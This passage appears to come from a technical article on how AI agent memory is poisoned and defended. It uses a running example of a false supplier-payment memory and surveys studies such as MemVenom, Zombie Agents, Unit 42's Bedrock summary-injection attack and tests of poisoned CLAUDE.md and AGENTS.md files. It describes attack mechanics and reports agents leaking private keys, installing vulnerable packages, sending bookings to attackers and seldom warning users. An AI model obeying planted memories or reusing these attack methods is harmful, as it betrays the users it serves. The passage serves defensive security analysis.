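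Accounts differ on whether A-Mem follows links between notes during retrieval. In the equations given by Xu and colleagues, the system selects only the k notes most similar to the question. In their overview of the architecture, it also fetches notes linked to the ones it finds, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) likewise describes an embedding search with link traversal. A developer needs to know whether the installed version follows links.

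Suppose the attacker had worded B clumsily, so that its similarity to Ana's question was 0.20 instead of 0.81. A search for the two most similar items among Ana's memories would return A (0.62) and C (0.48), and B would stay out of the prompt. But A and B are both about paying Norgate, so the model might well have linked them when it saved B. If the system follows links, retrieving Ana's true memory A also brings the planted memory B into the prompt.

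*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this effect in a memory that holds images as well as text. The attack targets a web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites. At each step, the agent uses a screenshot of the current page to search a graph of past observations. The attack adds three kinds of node to this graph and links them. The first contains a screenshot with a small visual trigger, tuned so that pages showing the trigger will match it. The second contains the attacker's task. The third contains an image designed to make the model put recalled memories ahead of the user's request.

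When Zhang and colleagues left out the screenshot node, the agent never retrieved the other two nodes, and the attack never succeeded. With all three, the agent retrieved planted material in 96% of cases and carried out the attacker's task in 94%. It found the screenshot by direct search and reached the other two nodes through links. Across three agents, four models and four types of harmful task, the overall success rate ranged from 22.5% to 99.2%. Most of that variation came from whether the model obeyed the planted material, since retrieval was above 90% in all but one of the 48 combinations.

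The attacker in these tests has more power than the one who wrote Ana's web page, because MemVenom inserts nodes and links directly. The tests therefore show what a planted link can do, but not how often a memory writer would create one. The trigger must also be visible on the page the agent is viewing. Without it, the agent rarely retrieved the planted nodes.

### Merging the wrong names

Suppose Ana's firm also buys from a company called Northgate. The two names look alike, and both companies are suppliers with payment accounts. If the language model treats them as the same company, it will attribute Northgate's account to Norgate. Ana may then receive a wrong answer even though every statement in the store was true and nobody attacked it.

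Graphiti's instructions tell the model to consider both names and summaries, and warn that duplicates may have different names. This is necessary because people write "Norgate", "Norgate Ltd" and "the Norgate people" for the same firm, so a simple comparison of spelling is not enough to identify duplicates. A firm with 200 suppliers has 19,900 possible pairs, so a system that wrongly merged one pair in 10,000 would make about two mistakes.

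The opposite error splits one supplier into two. If Ana's answer is linked to "Norgate Ltd" and the planted fact to "Norgate", a search that starts from "Norgate" finds only the planted fact. A system with stricter criteria for merging entities makes this error more often.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that many errors in graph memories now come from extracting entities rather than searching the graph. Rasmussen and colleagues report how accurately Zep answers questions, but this overall score doesn't show how often the system merges entities correctly. A developer can test this directly with a list of real suppliers that includes similar names and known aliases.

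Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) presents an attack that alters linguistic cues in a document collection so that the resulting graph breaks into fragments. Changing less than 0.05% of the text cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. The attack requires editing existing documents, which an outsider usually can't do to a memory store, but the result shows how sensitive graph extraction is to small changes in wording.

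### What a designer can restrict

The easiest restriction is to limit how many steps a search can take along links. If every entity has ten links and no two paths lead to the same entity, one step reaches 10 other entities, two steps reach 100 and three reach 910. In real graphs, overlapping paths reduce these numbers, but hubs with many links can increase them. Graphiti makes the speaker an entity, so much of what Ana says may connect to her node, and two steps from Norgate can lead through her to her hobby. A system can exclude paths through such hubs.

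A one-step limit does not exclude B, which is linked directly to Norgate. It also would not have stopped MemVenom if a single link joined the screenshot to the attacker's task. A stricter rule applies a similarity threshold to linked items too. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the clumsy version of B, which scores 0.20. It would also exclude many of the items that make links useful, since links are meant to find relevant facts that don't resemble the question. Filtering by relation type helps less. If the search accepts only facts about who pays Norgate, it removes C but keeps both A and B as candidates.

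The system could use more than names to decide whether to merge two entities. For suppliers, it could require a matching tax or supplier number, and keep uncertain pairs apart until someone confirms them. This prevents the Northgate error but leaves more duplicates. It does not affect B, which correctly refers to Norgate.

A system can address B by restricting what each source may change. A web page might be allowed to add a fact about Norgate but not to end one that Ana stated, merge two suppliers or rewrite the description of an existing note. Graphiti would then keep A as current, and Ana's assistant could report that the two facts conflict. To enforce this restriction, the system has to record where each fact came from. Graphiti already links every fact to the episode it came from, and Zep lets developers restrict a search to a particular source.

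Luo and colleagues suggest similar controls for shared graphs, including a check on whether the writer has authority over that type of fact and a rule about who can see unresolved conflicts. They did not test these controls, so it is unknown how many real updates they would miss. For example, if the firm really changed the account and the news arrived by email, the graph would keep showing the old one as current until Ana confirmed the change.

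## Ranking by recency and importance

People change jobs, addresses and bank accounts, so a memory system that ignores time keeps returning facts that are no longer true. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this using 468 facts that had changed in the real world, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the system stored every version and searched by cosine similarity, an outdated version ranked first for 53% of questions. Every version names the same athlete, so they all match the question about equally well.

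Systems use time in three ways to prevent this. A sliding window drops all but the latest turns or items. A decay term lowers an item's ranking score as it ages but leaves it in the store. A newest-wins rule replaces an older statement with a newer one about the same fact. All three work against Ana, because her true answer (A) is 30 days old and the planted one (B) is two days old. Some systems also rank by importance, which a language model usually judges from the text.

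### Adding recency to the score

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 simulated characters who live in a small virtual town and choose their actions with the help of a memory. The system ranks each memory by a sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance is a rating that a language model gives the memory when the system saves it. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Before adding the three, the system rescales each one so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

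scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The table applies this to Ana's question after the owner filter has removed D. In this example, the system has not retrieved any of the items since saving them and has rated them all equally important, so importance does not affect the ranking.

| Item | 0.995ʰ | Scaled recency | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the planted answer | 0.786 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
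| E, the hobby | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C, a harmless fact | 0.300 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A, the true answer | 0.027 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A ranks second by similarity alone but last once recency is added, behind a remark about a hobby, so even a system that retrieves three items would leave it out. A high importance rating wouldn't be enough to put A first, because B would still score higher, 1.78 to 1.72, if the model rated A the most important item and B the least.

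Retrieving an item also resets its recency. If the system admits two items, it returns B and E, and both count as fresh again. If Ana repeated her question straight away, B would score 2.00 and A would still score 0.72. The same rule could help A, but A would have outranked B today only if the system had retrieved A within the past four and a half hours.

Decay makes an unused planted memory fade, as a defender would want, only when the store is busy. Every item's recency shrinks by the same proportion over time, so the scaled values don't change until the system saves or retrieves something. In a store that Ana rarely uses, B could keep its score for a year. In a busy store, B loses nearly all its recency advantage over A within another month, but it still outranks A because it is more similar to the question. Newer items may push B out of the prompt, but they would then push out A as well.

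Adding recency gives an attacker a second way to get text into the prompt. The newest item always gets a full point for recency, whatever its subject, which is how the hobby outranked A. A planted email that arrives just before Ana makes her weekly payments therefore needs to resemble her question only a little. Developers can limit this risk by requiring a minimum similarity before they add recency. A minimum of 0.4 removes E, leaving B at 2.00, A at 0.42 and C at 0.36. A returns to second place, but B still leads.

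### Importance ratings

*Generative Agents* has a model rate each memory's importance from 1, for mundane events like brushing teeth, to 10, for events like a break-up. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Because the rating depends only on the text, whoever writes the text can influence it. A notice that payment details have changed will probably get a higher rating than Ana's passing remark about the account.

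Rescaling can magnify a small difference. If the model rates B at 4 and everything else at 3, B gets a full point for importance and the other items get none. B's total rises to 2.78, the same as if the model had rated it 10.

The ratings also determine when the agent writes general conclusions from its memories and saves them as new ones. It does this when the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, so sixteen texts rated 10 are enough. An attacker who can get several dramatic texts into the store could therefore influence both when the agent draws conclusions and which memories it draws them from.

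Repetition can have a similar effect, as Dash and colleagues found with summaries. Confident wording can also raise a model's estimate of how reliable a statement is. In tests reported in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), a confidently worded false statement received a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1.

### Text that renews itself

A sliding window limits how long a planted text can last. If the window holds 20 items, B drops out once 20 newer ones arrive, however well it matches the question. Ana's true answer drops out too, so a window is better for recent work than for facts she will need next month.

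To keep planted text in the window, an attacker has to get it saved again before it drops out. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built an attack that does this using only a web page. An agent reads the page during an ordinary task and saves the planted text to its memory. During later tasks, that text leads the agent back to the page, where it reads and saves the text again before the old copy leaves the window.

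They tested web agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each agent first did three tasks that led it to the attacker's page, then 20 unrelated ones, such as looking up a price. Four ordinary injections, which could not renew themselves, dropped to 0% retention once newer turns had filled the window. The self-renewing text was still present after every round, for a retention rate of 100%.

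The researchers also attacked agents that search a vector store, a database of embeddings. Such a store doesn't drop entries as they age, so the attacker's problem is getting the injected text retrieved for unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues surrounded the text with sentences on many common subjects, much as InjecMEM covers a topic with cues. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to the page, a store of 3,000 entries contained about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for the ordinary injections. A search for the 50 most similar entries returned about 23 copies, while 50 entries picked at random would have included about four.

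Ana's assistant is unlikely to visit the same malicious page 300 times by chance, so the vector-store figures apply to a heavily polluted memory. The window test is more worrying because it needed only three exposures.

How often the agent carried out the attacker's command depended heavily on what it saved. It did so in about 77% of rounds when it kept the raw history, about 12% when a language model first rewrote the history as reflections, and between 3% and 15% with refined lessons. Yang and colleagues don't regard this rewriting as an adequate defence, because a command that survives it can become a permanent rule. Three kinds of protective prompt lowered the success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points and left it above 60%. The renewal depends on the agent being able to revisit the page, so blocking the page's address should break the cycle, but Yang and colleagues did not test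 this.

### When the newest statement wins

Murshed compared several ways to prefer current facts. Some keep every version of a fact and change the ranking, while others overwrite the old version when a new one arrives.

| Method | Current version first (%) | Outdated version first (%) | Both versions in the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4 | 53.0 | 97.4 |
| Similarity plus a recency term | 78.4 | 20.3 | 93.6 |
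| Two most similar items, newest first | 92.5 | 4.9 | 97.4 |
| Overwrite a sufficiently similar item | 85.9 | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Overwrite when the full name matches | 97.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In this test, the newest version is always the true one. If an attacker planted the newest version, the same figures would measure how reliably each method promotes it. Overwriting is the most dangerous method because it removes the older version, A. Reordering puts the newer version, B, first but usually leaves A in the prompt, where the model might detect the conflict.

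Developers still have a good reason to overwrite, because conflicting versions can confuse the model. One of the two models that Murshed tested answered less accurately after the reordering. Murshed also points out that these methods assume trustworthy timestamps and facts that arrive in order, and B satisfies both assumptions because it is newer than A.

Ana's own corrections may be less successful than an attacker's. To replace a fact, the system must recognise that two statements are about the same thing. When every later mention used a short form of the name, the share of current versions ranked first fell from 85.9% to 51.3% for the similarity method and from 97.2% to 16.9% for the exact match. People often use short forms, but an attacker can write the name in full. Real updates may also be implicit, while an attacker can state that the old account has closed. *STALE* (2026) tests implicit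 conflicts, and in it the best model scored 55.2% and most memory systems scored below 10%.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests this kind of announcement, such as an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents saved 98% of the planted texts, and these changed the agents' later behaviour 60% of the time on average. The existing memories covered one simulated working week and the planted text came afterwards, so it was always the newest. The study doesn't separate the effect of recency from that of similarity.

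Systems differ in how they apply recency. According to *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), some keep one current value when they write to memory, others resolve conflicts when they read from it, and some order facts by the date stated in the text. Ordering by stated date gives an attacker direct control over how recent a false notice appears, because the notice can include any date. The order in which a system merges experiences matters even when they are all genuine, and *MemForm* (2026) treats changing that order as an attack in itself.

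A safer version of the rule keeps the old fact and makes replacement harder. Like Graphiti, the store in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) retires old facts instead of deleting them, so a developer could restore A after discovering the attack. Until then, ordinary searches return only B. *MEMOIR* (2026) retires the older of two items only when their similarity is at least 0.85, there is a sign of contradiction, and a language model that judges the pair in three ways approves. Its makers have not yet tested this rule at scale, and a plain false update such as B could meet all these conditions.

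A benchmark can lead developers to give new facts too much weight. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes the conflict-resolution test in MemoryAgentBench, where the latest stored fact counts as correct even if it contradicts real-world knowledge. A system that scores well on this test favors the latest fact, which helps an attacker who injects a false one.

On Singh's test with unreliable, contradictory and outdated statements, newest-wins scored 67 out of 100, a language model that read all the raw memories scored 90, and a method that weighted each statement by its reliability scored 100. On three ordinary conversations, newest-wins did no worse than the reliability-weighted method, so a developer who tests only on such conversations won't see the weakness.

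The elaborate method stores a probability for each possible answer and updates it with every new statement. Without the reliability weights, it behaves much like newest-wins. With Singh's settings, if the true account starts at 100%, one false statement raises the false account's probability to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%.

### Forgetting what goes unused

Some systems go beyond lowering a score and eventually forget the item. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, based their rule on the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described:

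R = e^(−t/S)

R is the share of the memory that remains, t is the time since the system last recalled it, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero, which makes the system less likely to forget the memory. Zhong and colleagues designed the model to make an AI companion seem more natural, and they call it exploratory and highly simplified.

If t is in days, a memory that the system has never recalled falls to 0.1% after a week. One that it has recalled five times is still at 31% a week after the last recall. B would gain strength every time Ana asked about Norgate. If B kept A out of the prompt, A would fade, and the system would forget the evidence that B is false.

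Wang and colleagues tested whether their MemPoison attack still works when the system forgets some of its memories. Its success rate fell from 95% to 90% between 10 and 40 rounds of harmless conversation after the attack, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell further, from 94% to 86%. The attack's success rate barely changed under a policy that updates old memories, going from 96% to 95%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can present the planted text as important so that the system keeps it.

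A system could instead forget the memories that prove least useful. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) explains that a memory the system never retrieves has no chance to prove useful, so its estimated value is near zero whether it is worthless or vital. If B keeps A out of the prompt, A looks useless by this measure. The problem affected 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark and 67% in another. Randomly adding memories to the store or removing them didn't solve it, and forgetting by the resulting estimates did no better than chance.

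Behnam and Wang's solution is to reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. This raised the chance that a needed memory scored above an unneeded one from 54% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. But the reserved places also let in planted memories that would never have ranked high enough otherwise. In one of Behnam and Wang's examples, with 32 memories, two reserved places and 90 requests, every memory enters the prompt five or six times. Rules based on recency or frequency avoid this problem because they don't need such estimates, but they have the weaknesses described above.

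### Forgetting as a repair

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, proposed using selective forgetting to repair a poisoned store. Their method, DREAM, gives each memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight. Between tasks, it repeats these steps:

1. Add a little random noise to every stored embedding.
2. Score how well each embedding withstands the noise.
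3. Flag any memory whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average.
4. Reduce the weight of suspicious memories and restore the weight of useful ones that pass the test.

The reduction multiplies the weight by e^(−λ), where:

λ = λ₀ (1 + ks)(1 − c)

Here s is the suspicion a memory has built up over earlier rounds, c is its record of contributing to successful tasks, and λ₀ and k are settings. With the medical agent's settings (λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10), a memory with full suspicion and no record of contributing to successful tasks keeps about 1% of its weight after one round.

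The table shows the results against AgentPoison, which hides a trigger in the user's question. Attack success is the share of tasks that ended as the attacker intended.

| Agent and data | Model | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, DREAM (%) | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, DREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 45.8 | 75.0 |
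| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 57.1 |
| Question answering | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 61.2 |
| Question answering | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0 | 3.5 | 28.0 | 47.0 |

In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut MINJA's attack success rate from 90.7% to 1.6% on eICU and from 63.4% to zero on MIMIC-III. On question answering, DREAM cut the rate from 90.8% to 12.0%, while a language model that audited the retrieved memories stopped every attack.

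A batch of ten questions took 178 seconds and 46,484 tokens with DREAM. The four other defences took between 214 and 433 seconds and between 56,926 and 74,666 tokens. These figures compare DREAM only with other defences, so they don't measure how much time and how many tokens it adds to an undefended agent.

The method needs careful tuning. The best noise level for the question-answering agent was six times that for the medical agent, and raising k too far cut its accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%. With a different embedding model and GPT-5.4-mini, its accuracy under DREAM was 36.5%, lower than under any of the other four defences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the test worked could try to write text that passes it, though they consider this difficult.

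B might pass without any such effort. Two of the three terms in the stability score depend only on how similar an embedding stays to its original after noise is added, and noise of the same strength disturbs all embeddings of equal length about equally. The third term also compares the embedding with the average of the store. None of the terms depends on whether the text is true, and B is an ordinary sentence about the same supplier as A.

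The record of usefulness could even favour B. DREAM divides the credit for a successful task among the retrieved memories, giving more to those with higher retrieval scores. If the assistant pays the wrong account and the system counts the payment as a success, B gets most of the credit, and A gets none if it wasn't retrieved. In Liu and colleagues' tests, legitimate memories kept nearly all their weight. But under their rule, a memory with no record of usefulness decays even if it doesn't look suspicious. With the medical agent's settings, it loses a third of its weight each round and 98% over the ten rounds of one forgetting step. Whether A survives would depend on how much credit the developer initially gives new memories.

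## Deciding how many memories enter the prompt

Once a system has ranked the eligible memories, it has to decide how far down the list to go. Four policies are common:

- load everything, so that all eligible memories enter every prompt;
- take the top k, however weak the match;
- require a minimum similarity, so that the number of memories varies with the question;
- let a language model read the memories and choose.

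Many systems combine them, as Mem0 does by default.

### Why no cutoff returns A without B

After the owner filter, Ana's store contains the planted answer B (0.81), her true answer A (0.62), the harmless fact C (0.48) and the hobby E (0.12). A similarity threshold admits the items that score above it.

| Threshold | Items admitted |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.12 | B, A, C, E |
| Above 0.12, up to 0.48 | B, A, C |
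| Above 0.48, up to 0.62 | B, A |
| Above 0.62, up to 0.81 | B |
| Above 0.81 | None |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the model both answers. A developer who raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce injection risk removes Ana's answer and keeps the attacker's. Top-k has the same limitation, because both policies take items in order from the top of the list, so any setting that admits an item also admits every item ranked above it.

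A small k helps when legitimate memories outrank the planted one, as in Sunil and colleagues' test with six legitimate records. The best k therefore depends on how closely the attacker guessed the question. A small k keeps the planted text out if the guess was vague, but if it was close, a larger k at least brings in the true statement and gives the model a chance to notice the conflict. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

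### Which policy the main assistants use

Published accounts of the large consumer assistants rely partly on system prompts that users have extracted. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues described ChatGPT and the agent OpenClaw as loading all memories into the prompt. They likened Claude's memory, which consists of summaries of past conversations written by a language model, to selection by a model. They built their own memory setup for Gemini because the extracted prompts showed no comparable tool for writing memories.

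Three months earlier, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all usually add a fixed set of memories to the prompt when a conversation starts. The two papers agree about ChatGPT but not about Claude. Both predate the second half of 2026, so anyone judging one of these products should check its current documentation.

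Coding agents mix two of the policies. According to *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026), Claude Code automatically loads instruction files named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These files can point to others, such as notes on the user's preferences, which the agent reads only if it decides to.

### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues compared these policies using six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 400 false memories that an attacker might want an assistant to keep. Half were conversational, such as an invented health condition or a preference for a brand. The other half were meant to influence an agent's actions, such as by making it send backups to an outsider's server. In each group, the user's later request was related to the false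 memory in half the cases and unrelated in the rest.

To measure retrieval separately from writing, the researchers always put a planted memory in the store, even when an attack would have failed to put it there. They asked each model directly to save the false statement and stored the model's paraphrase. When a model refused, they used a paraphrase from one that had agreed.

They then tried two ways of selecting memories. In the first, a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the request and the whole store and picked memories based on usefulness. In the second, an embedding search returned the 5 or 15 closest memories, with no minimum similarity score. The table shows how often the planted memory reached the prompt, as a range across the six models.

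| Planted memory | Later request | Chosen by a model (%) | Top 5 by embedding (%) | Top 15 by embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Related | 90–95 | 90–92 | 97–99 |
| Conversational | Unrelated | 3–8 | 3–6 | 34–44 |
| Agent action | Related | 94–98 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent action | Unrelated | 13–18 | 98–99 | 99 |

All six assistants used the same selector, so the spread in its column reflects chance and how each assistant had phrased the memory. The columns allow only a rough comparison of the methods, because the researchers enlarged the store to between 40 and 60 memories for the embedding search.

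When the request was related, as Ana's question about Norgate is, every method retrieved the planted memory at least 90% of the time. The choice of method mattered only for unrelated requests, where cutting k from 15 to 5 reduced the retrieval of conversational memories from about 40% to about 5%. Picking memories at random from a store of that size would include the planted one 25% to 38% of the time when k is 15, and 8% to 13% when k is 5. For unrelated requests, setting k to 15 was therefore no better than chance at keeping the planted memory out of the prompt, while setting it to 5 was somewhat better.

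The agent memories did not follow this pattern. Even when only five memories could enter the prompt, the embedding search returned them for nearly every unrelated request. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity in meaning between requests to an agent and instructions about how to work. The other memories in the store probably contributed, because they came from PersistBench and consist of facts and opinions about a person. A planted rule about files or servers may have been the only item that resembled a work request. In an agent's real store, ordinary working notes could also match the request and take some of those five places.

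The model-based selector did much better on these cases, at 13% to 18% (an appendix gives 19% as the upper end). It could classify a rule about backups as irrelevant to a request about something else, even though both sound like office work.

### From retrieval to a successful attack

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often the models acted on a planted memory that was already in the prompt. On related requests, the memory influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it influenced 0% to 6% of conversations and 6% to 17% of agent tasks. A planted memory seems to work best when the model can mistake it for useful context, such as a preference or a workplace rule.

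These conditional rates exclude attempts that failed at an earlier stage, so the end-to-end rates are lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and related agent tasks, the false memory entered the store in 65.0% of attempts. The selector retrieved 96.9% of those memories, and the model acted on 95.2% of the ones it received.

0.650 × 0.969 × 0.952 = 0.600

The attack therefore succeeded in 60.0% of attempts. The conditional rates can be misleading. On the same kind of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 3 of 100 false memories. The selector retrieved all three and the model acted on all three, so the retrieval and action rates were both 100%, but the overall attack success rate was 3%.

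The next table gives end-to-end rates for five of the models, without DeepSeek. Each cell shows the average, followed by the range.

| Planted memory | Later request | Load everything (%) | Chosen by a model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Related | 61.0 (41–80) | 58.8 (41–74) |
| Conversational | Unrelated | 2.0 (0–5) | 0.4 (0–1) |
| Agent action | Related | 50.8 (3–68) | 51.4 (3–66) |
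| Agent action | Unrelated | 7.8 (0–11) | 2.6 (0–5) |

Compared with loading every memory, using the selector cut successful attacks on requests unrelated to the planted memory by two-thirds or more, but made almost no difference to attacks on related ones. The benefit therefore depends on what the user asks for. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, five of them related to the planted memory. At these average rates, an attempted attack would lead to about ten harmful actions if the system loads every memory and about five if a model chooses which to load. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 95 unrelated requests.

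The researchers also estimated end-to-end rates for the embedding search, which reached 27.5% for unrelated agent tasks. That figure is probably too high, because they multiplied the embedding search's retrieval rate by the rate at which models acted on memories the selector chose. The selector passes on only the few planted memories that seem relevant to the task, and models are more likely to act on those. GPT-5.4 acted on 27.3% of the memories the selector chose, compared with 13.9% when everything was in the prompt. The embedding search retrieved the planted memory nearly every time, so the lower rate is the better guide. It gives a success rate of about 11% for GPT-5.4 instead of the estimated 21.6%.

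The models seldom warned the user about the planted memory. In 1,200 agent runs with it in the prompt, they openly refused it 86 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 49 of those. When the other models didn't act on the memory, they usually carried on with the task without mentioning it. The user then has no reason to delete the memory, and it can enter the prompt again in a later session.

Attacks can also plant false memories in real products. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. The test covered only writing to memory, and because it reused successful attacks, it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

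### What a minimum similarity costs

PersistBench shows how much useful personalisation a similarity threshold can cost. The benchmark has no attacker, and its memories are ordinary facts about fictional users, between 4 and 16 for each question. It measures three kinds of failure:

- an irrelevant memory distorts the answer (200 questions);
- the model defers to a belief in the user's memories when the question calls for an objective answer (200 questions);
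- the model fails to make full use of a memory that the answer needs (100 questions).

One question in the first group comes from a user whose friend wants some space. The memory store records that a former partner ended a relationship with the same words. Models matched the phrase and gave advice as though the friendship were over.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues first gave 18 models every memory. The median model failed on 53% of questions in the first group and about 97% in the second. Failure rates in everyday use should be lower, because the researchers searched for questions that models fail and counted a question as failed if any one of three answers was bad. When they randomly swapped memories among questions, failures in the first group fell by a factor of 2 to 12. These failures therefore come mostly from memories superficially related to the question.

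They then embedded each memory and included it in the prompt only if its similarity to the question was above a threshold, which they raised in steps from 0 to 0.6. They also tried using GPT-OSS-20B to select the memories. The table shows average failure rates.

| Selection | Irrelevant memory distorts answer (%) | Model defers to user's belief (%) | Useful memory not fully used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
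| Minimum similarity of 0 | 50 | 88 | 20 |
| Minimum similarity of 0.6 | 0 | 14 | 97 |
| Chosen by a model | 31 | Nearly unchanged | 27 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the system stopped irrelevant memories from distorting answers, but it also failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory, which is close to switching memory off. This threshold would probably exclude many planted memories as well, but one phrased like the expected question would be among the last excluded, after Ana's casual remark about the account.

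A threshold of 0.6 also means little outside this test, which used one embedding model. Some embedding models give high scores even to unrelated texts, and with one of those, the same threshold might exclude nothing. A developer has to choose the value by testing it on real questions, and should count the useful memories it excludes as well as the harmful ones.

The selector was a milder compromise, reducing distortion by irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% but raising failures to use a needed memory from 19% to 27%. It barely affected deference to the user's beliefs, which still occurred on 48% to 98% of questions, depending on the model. A belief about the subject of the question is relevant, so a selector that filters by relevance can be expected to admit it. It can be expected to admit a false answer about which account pays Norgate for the same reason.

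A selector could filter memories by danger instead of relevance. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a screen that reviews each retrieved memory and removes those with hidden directives that could alter the agent's behaviour. It works alongside a policy, with three levels of strictness, on what the agent may save. Like the injection detectors described earlier, the screen would probably miss a plain false statement such as B.

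### Memory that enters every prompt

When a system loads every memory into the prompt, an attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask. The malicious memory is loaded in every session until it is deleted. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the consequences in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025). The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developing agents.

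At the end of each session, Bedrock has a language model summarise the conversation. It then places the summary in the system instructions of later sessions, for up to 365 days. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a travel guide that contains hidden text.
2. The assistant reads the page and answers normally, because the hidden text targets the summary and not the conversation.
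3. The summarising model receives the page as part of the session. The hidden text imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the model's instructions, so that part of the page looks like an instruction.
4. The model writes the attacker's instructions into the summary, under a topic of their own.
5. Days later, the user books a trip in a new session. The assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's website.

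The summary enters every session, so the booking request did not need to resemble the travel guide. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, but this didn't protect the user who opened the link. Putting the summary among the system instructions also makes the model more likely to obey it, so this design raises the third factor of the attack product as well as the second.

Unit 42 showed that the attack can work but reported no success rate. The researchers also left Bedrock's optional protections off. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on its filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections stop this particular version.

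Small chances of harm also add up when a memory enters every session. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the most cautious model acted on planted memories in 6% of unrelated agent tasks. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful action over 20 independent tasks would be 71%. The true figure is probably lower, because 6% is an average over many planted memories, some of which fit few other tasks.

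The files that coding agents load automatically carry a similar risk. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three harmful instructions at a time. The first, placed in the file that loads automatically, told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key. The second told it to use an outdated software package with known security holes, and the third told it to recommend a particular credit card. Both were in files that the agent reads only if it chooses to. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task, ten times for each combination.

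| Agent and model | Private key, automatic file (%) | Outdated package, optional file (%) | Credit card, optional file (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The columns show that optional reading can offer very little protection, because an agent that followed the planted instruction in all ten runs must have opened the file every time. Each file contained a different instruction, so the columns can't be used to tell whether automatic loading is more dangerous than optional reading. The zeros are also uncertain, since an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail in all ten runs about 6% of the time.

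Gadgil and colleagues planted these instructions by hand. They tried to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files, but this did not readily succeed. Attackers may have easier routes, such as planting instructions in files that developers often copy whole from public collections.

A model can refuse an instruction and still leave it in the memory file. In a longer test, each agent did a task that could trigger the attack, then an unrelated task, then another that could trigger it. Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction about the private key but left it in the file every time, so a user who later switched to a cheaper model would expose that model to the same instruction. Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in 60% of the first tasks and 100% of the last ones, because the harmful code it had already written made the instruction look like normal practice in the project.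 GPT-5.2 removed the instruction in every run.

GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but in one case that Gadgil and colleagues describe, it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md. The instruction would then enter the prompt in every session, rather than only when the agent opened a particular file.

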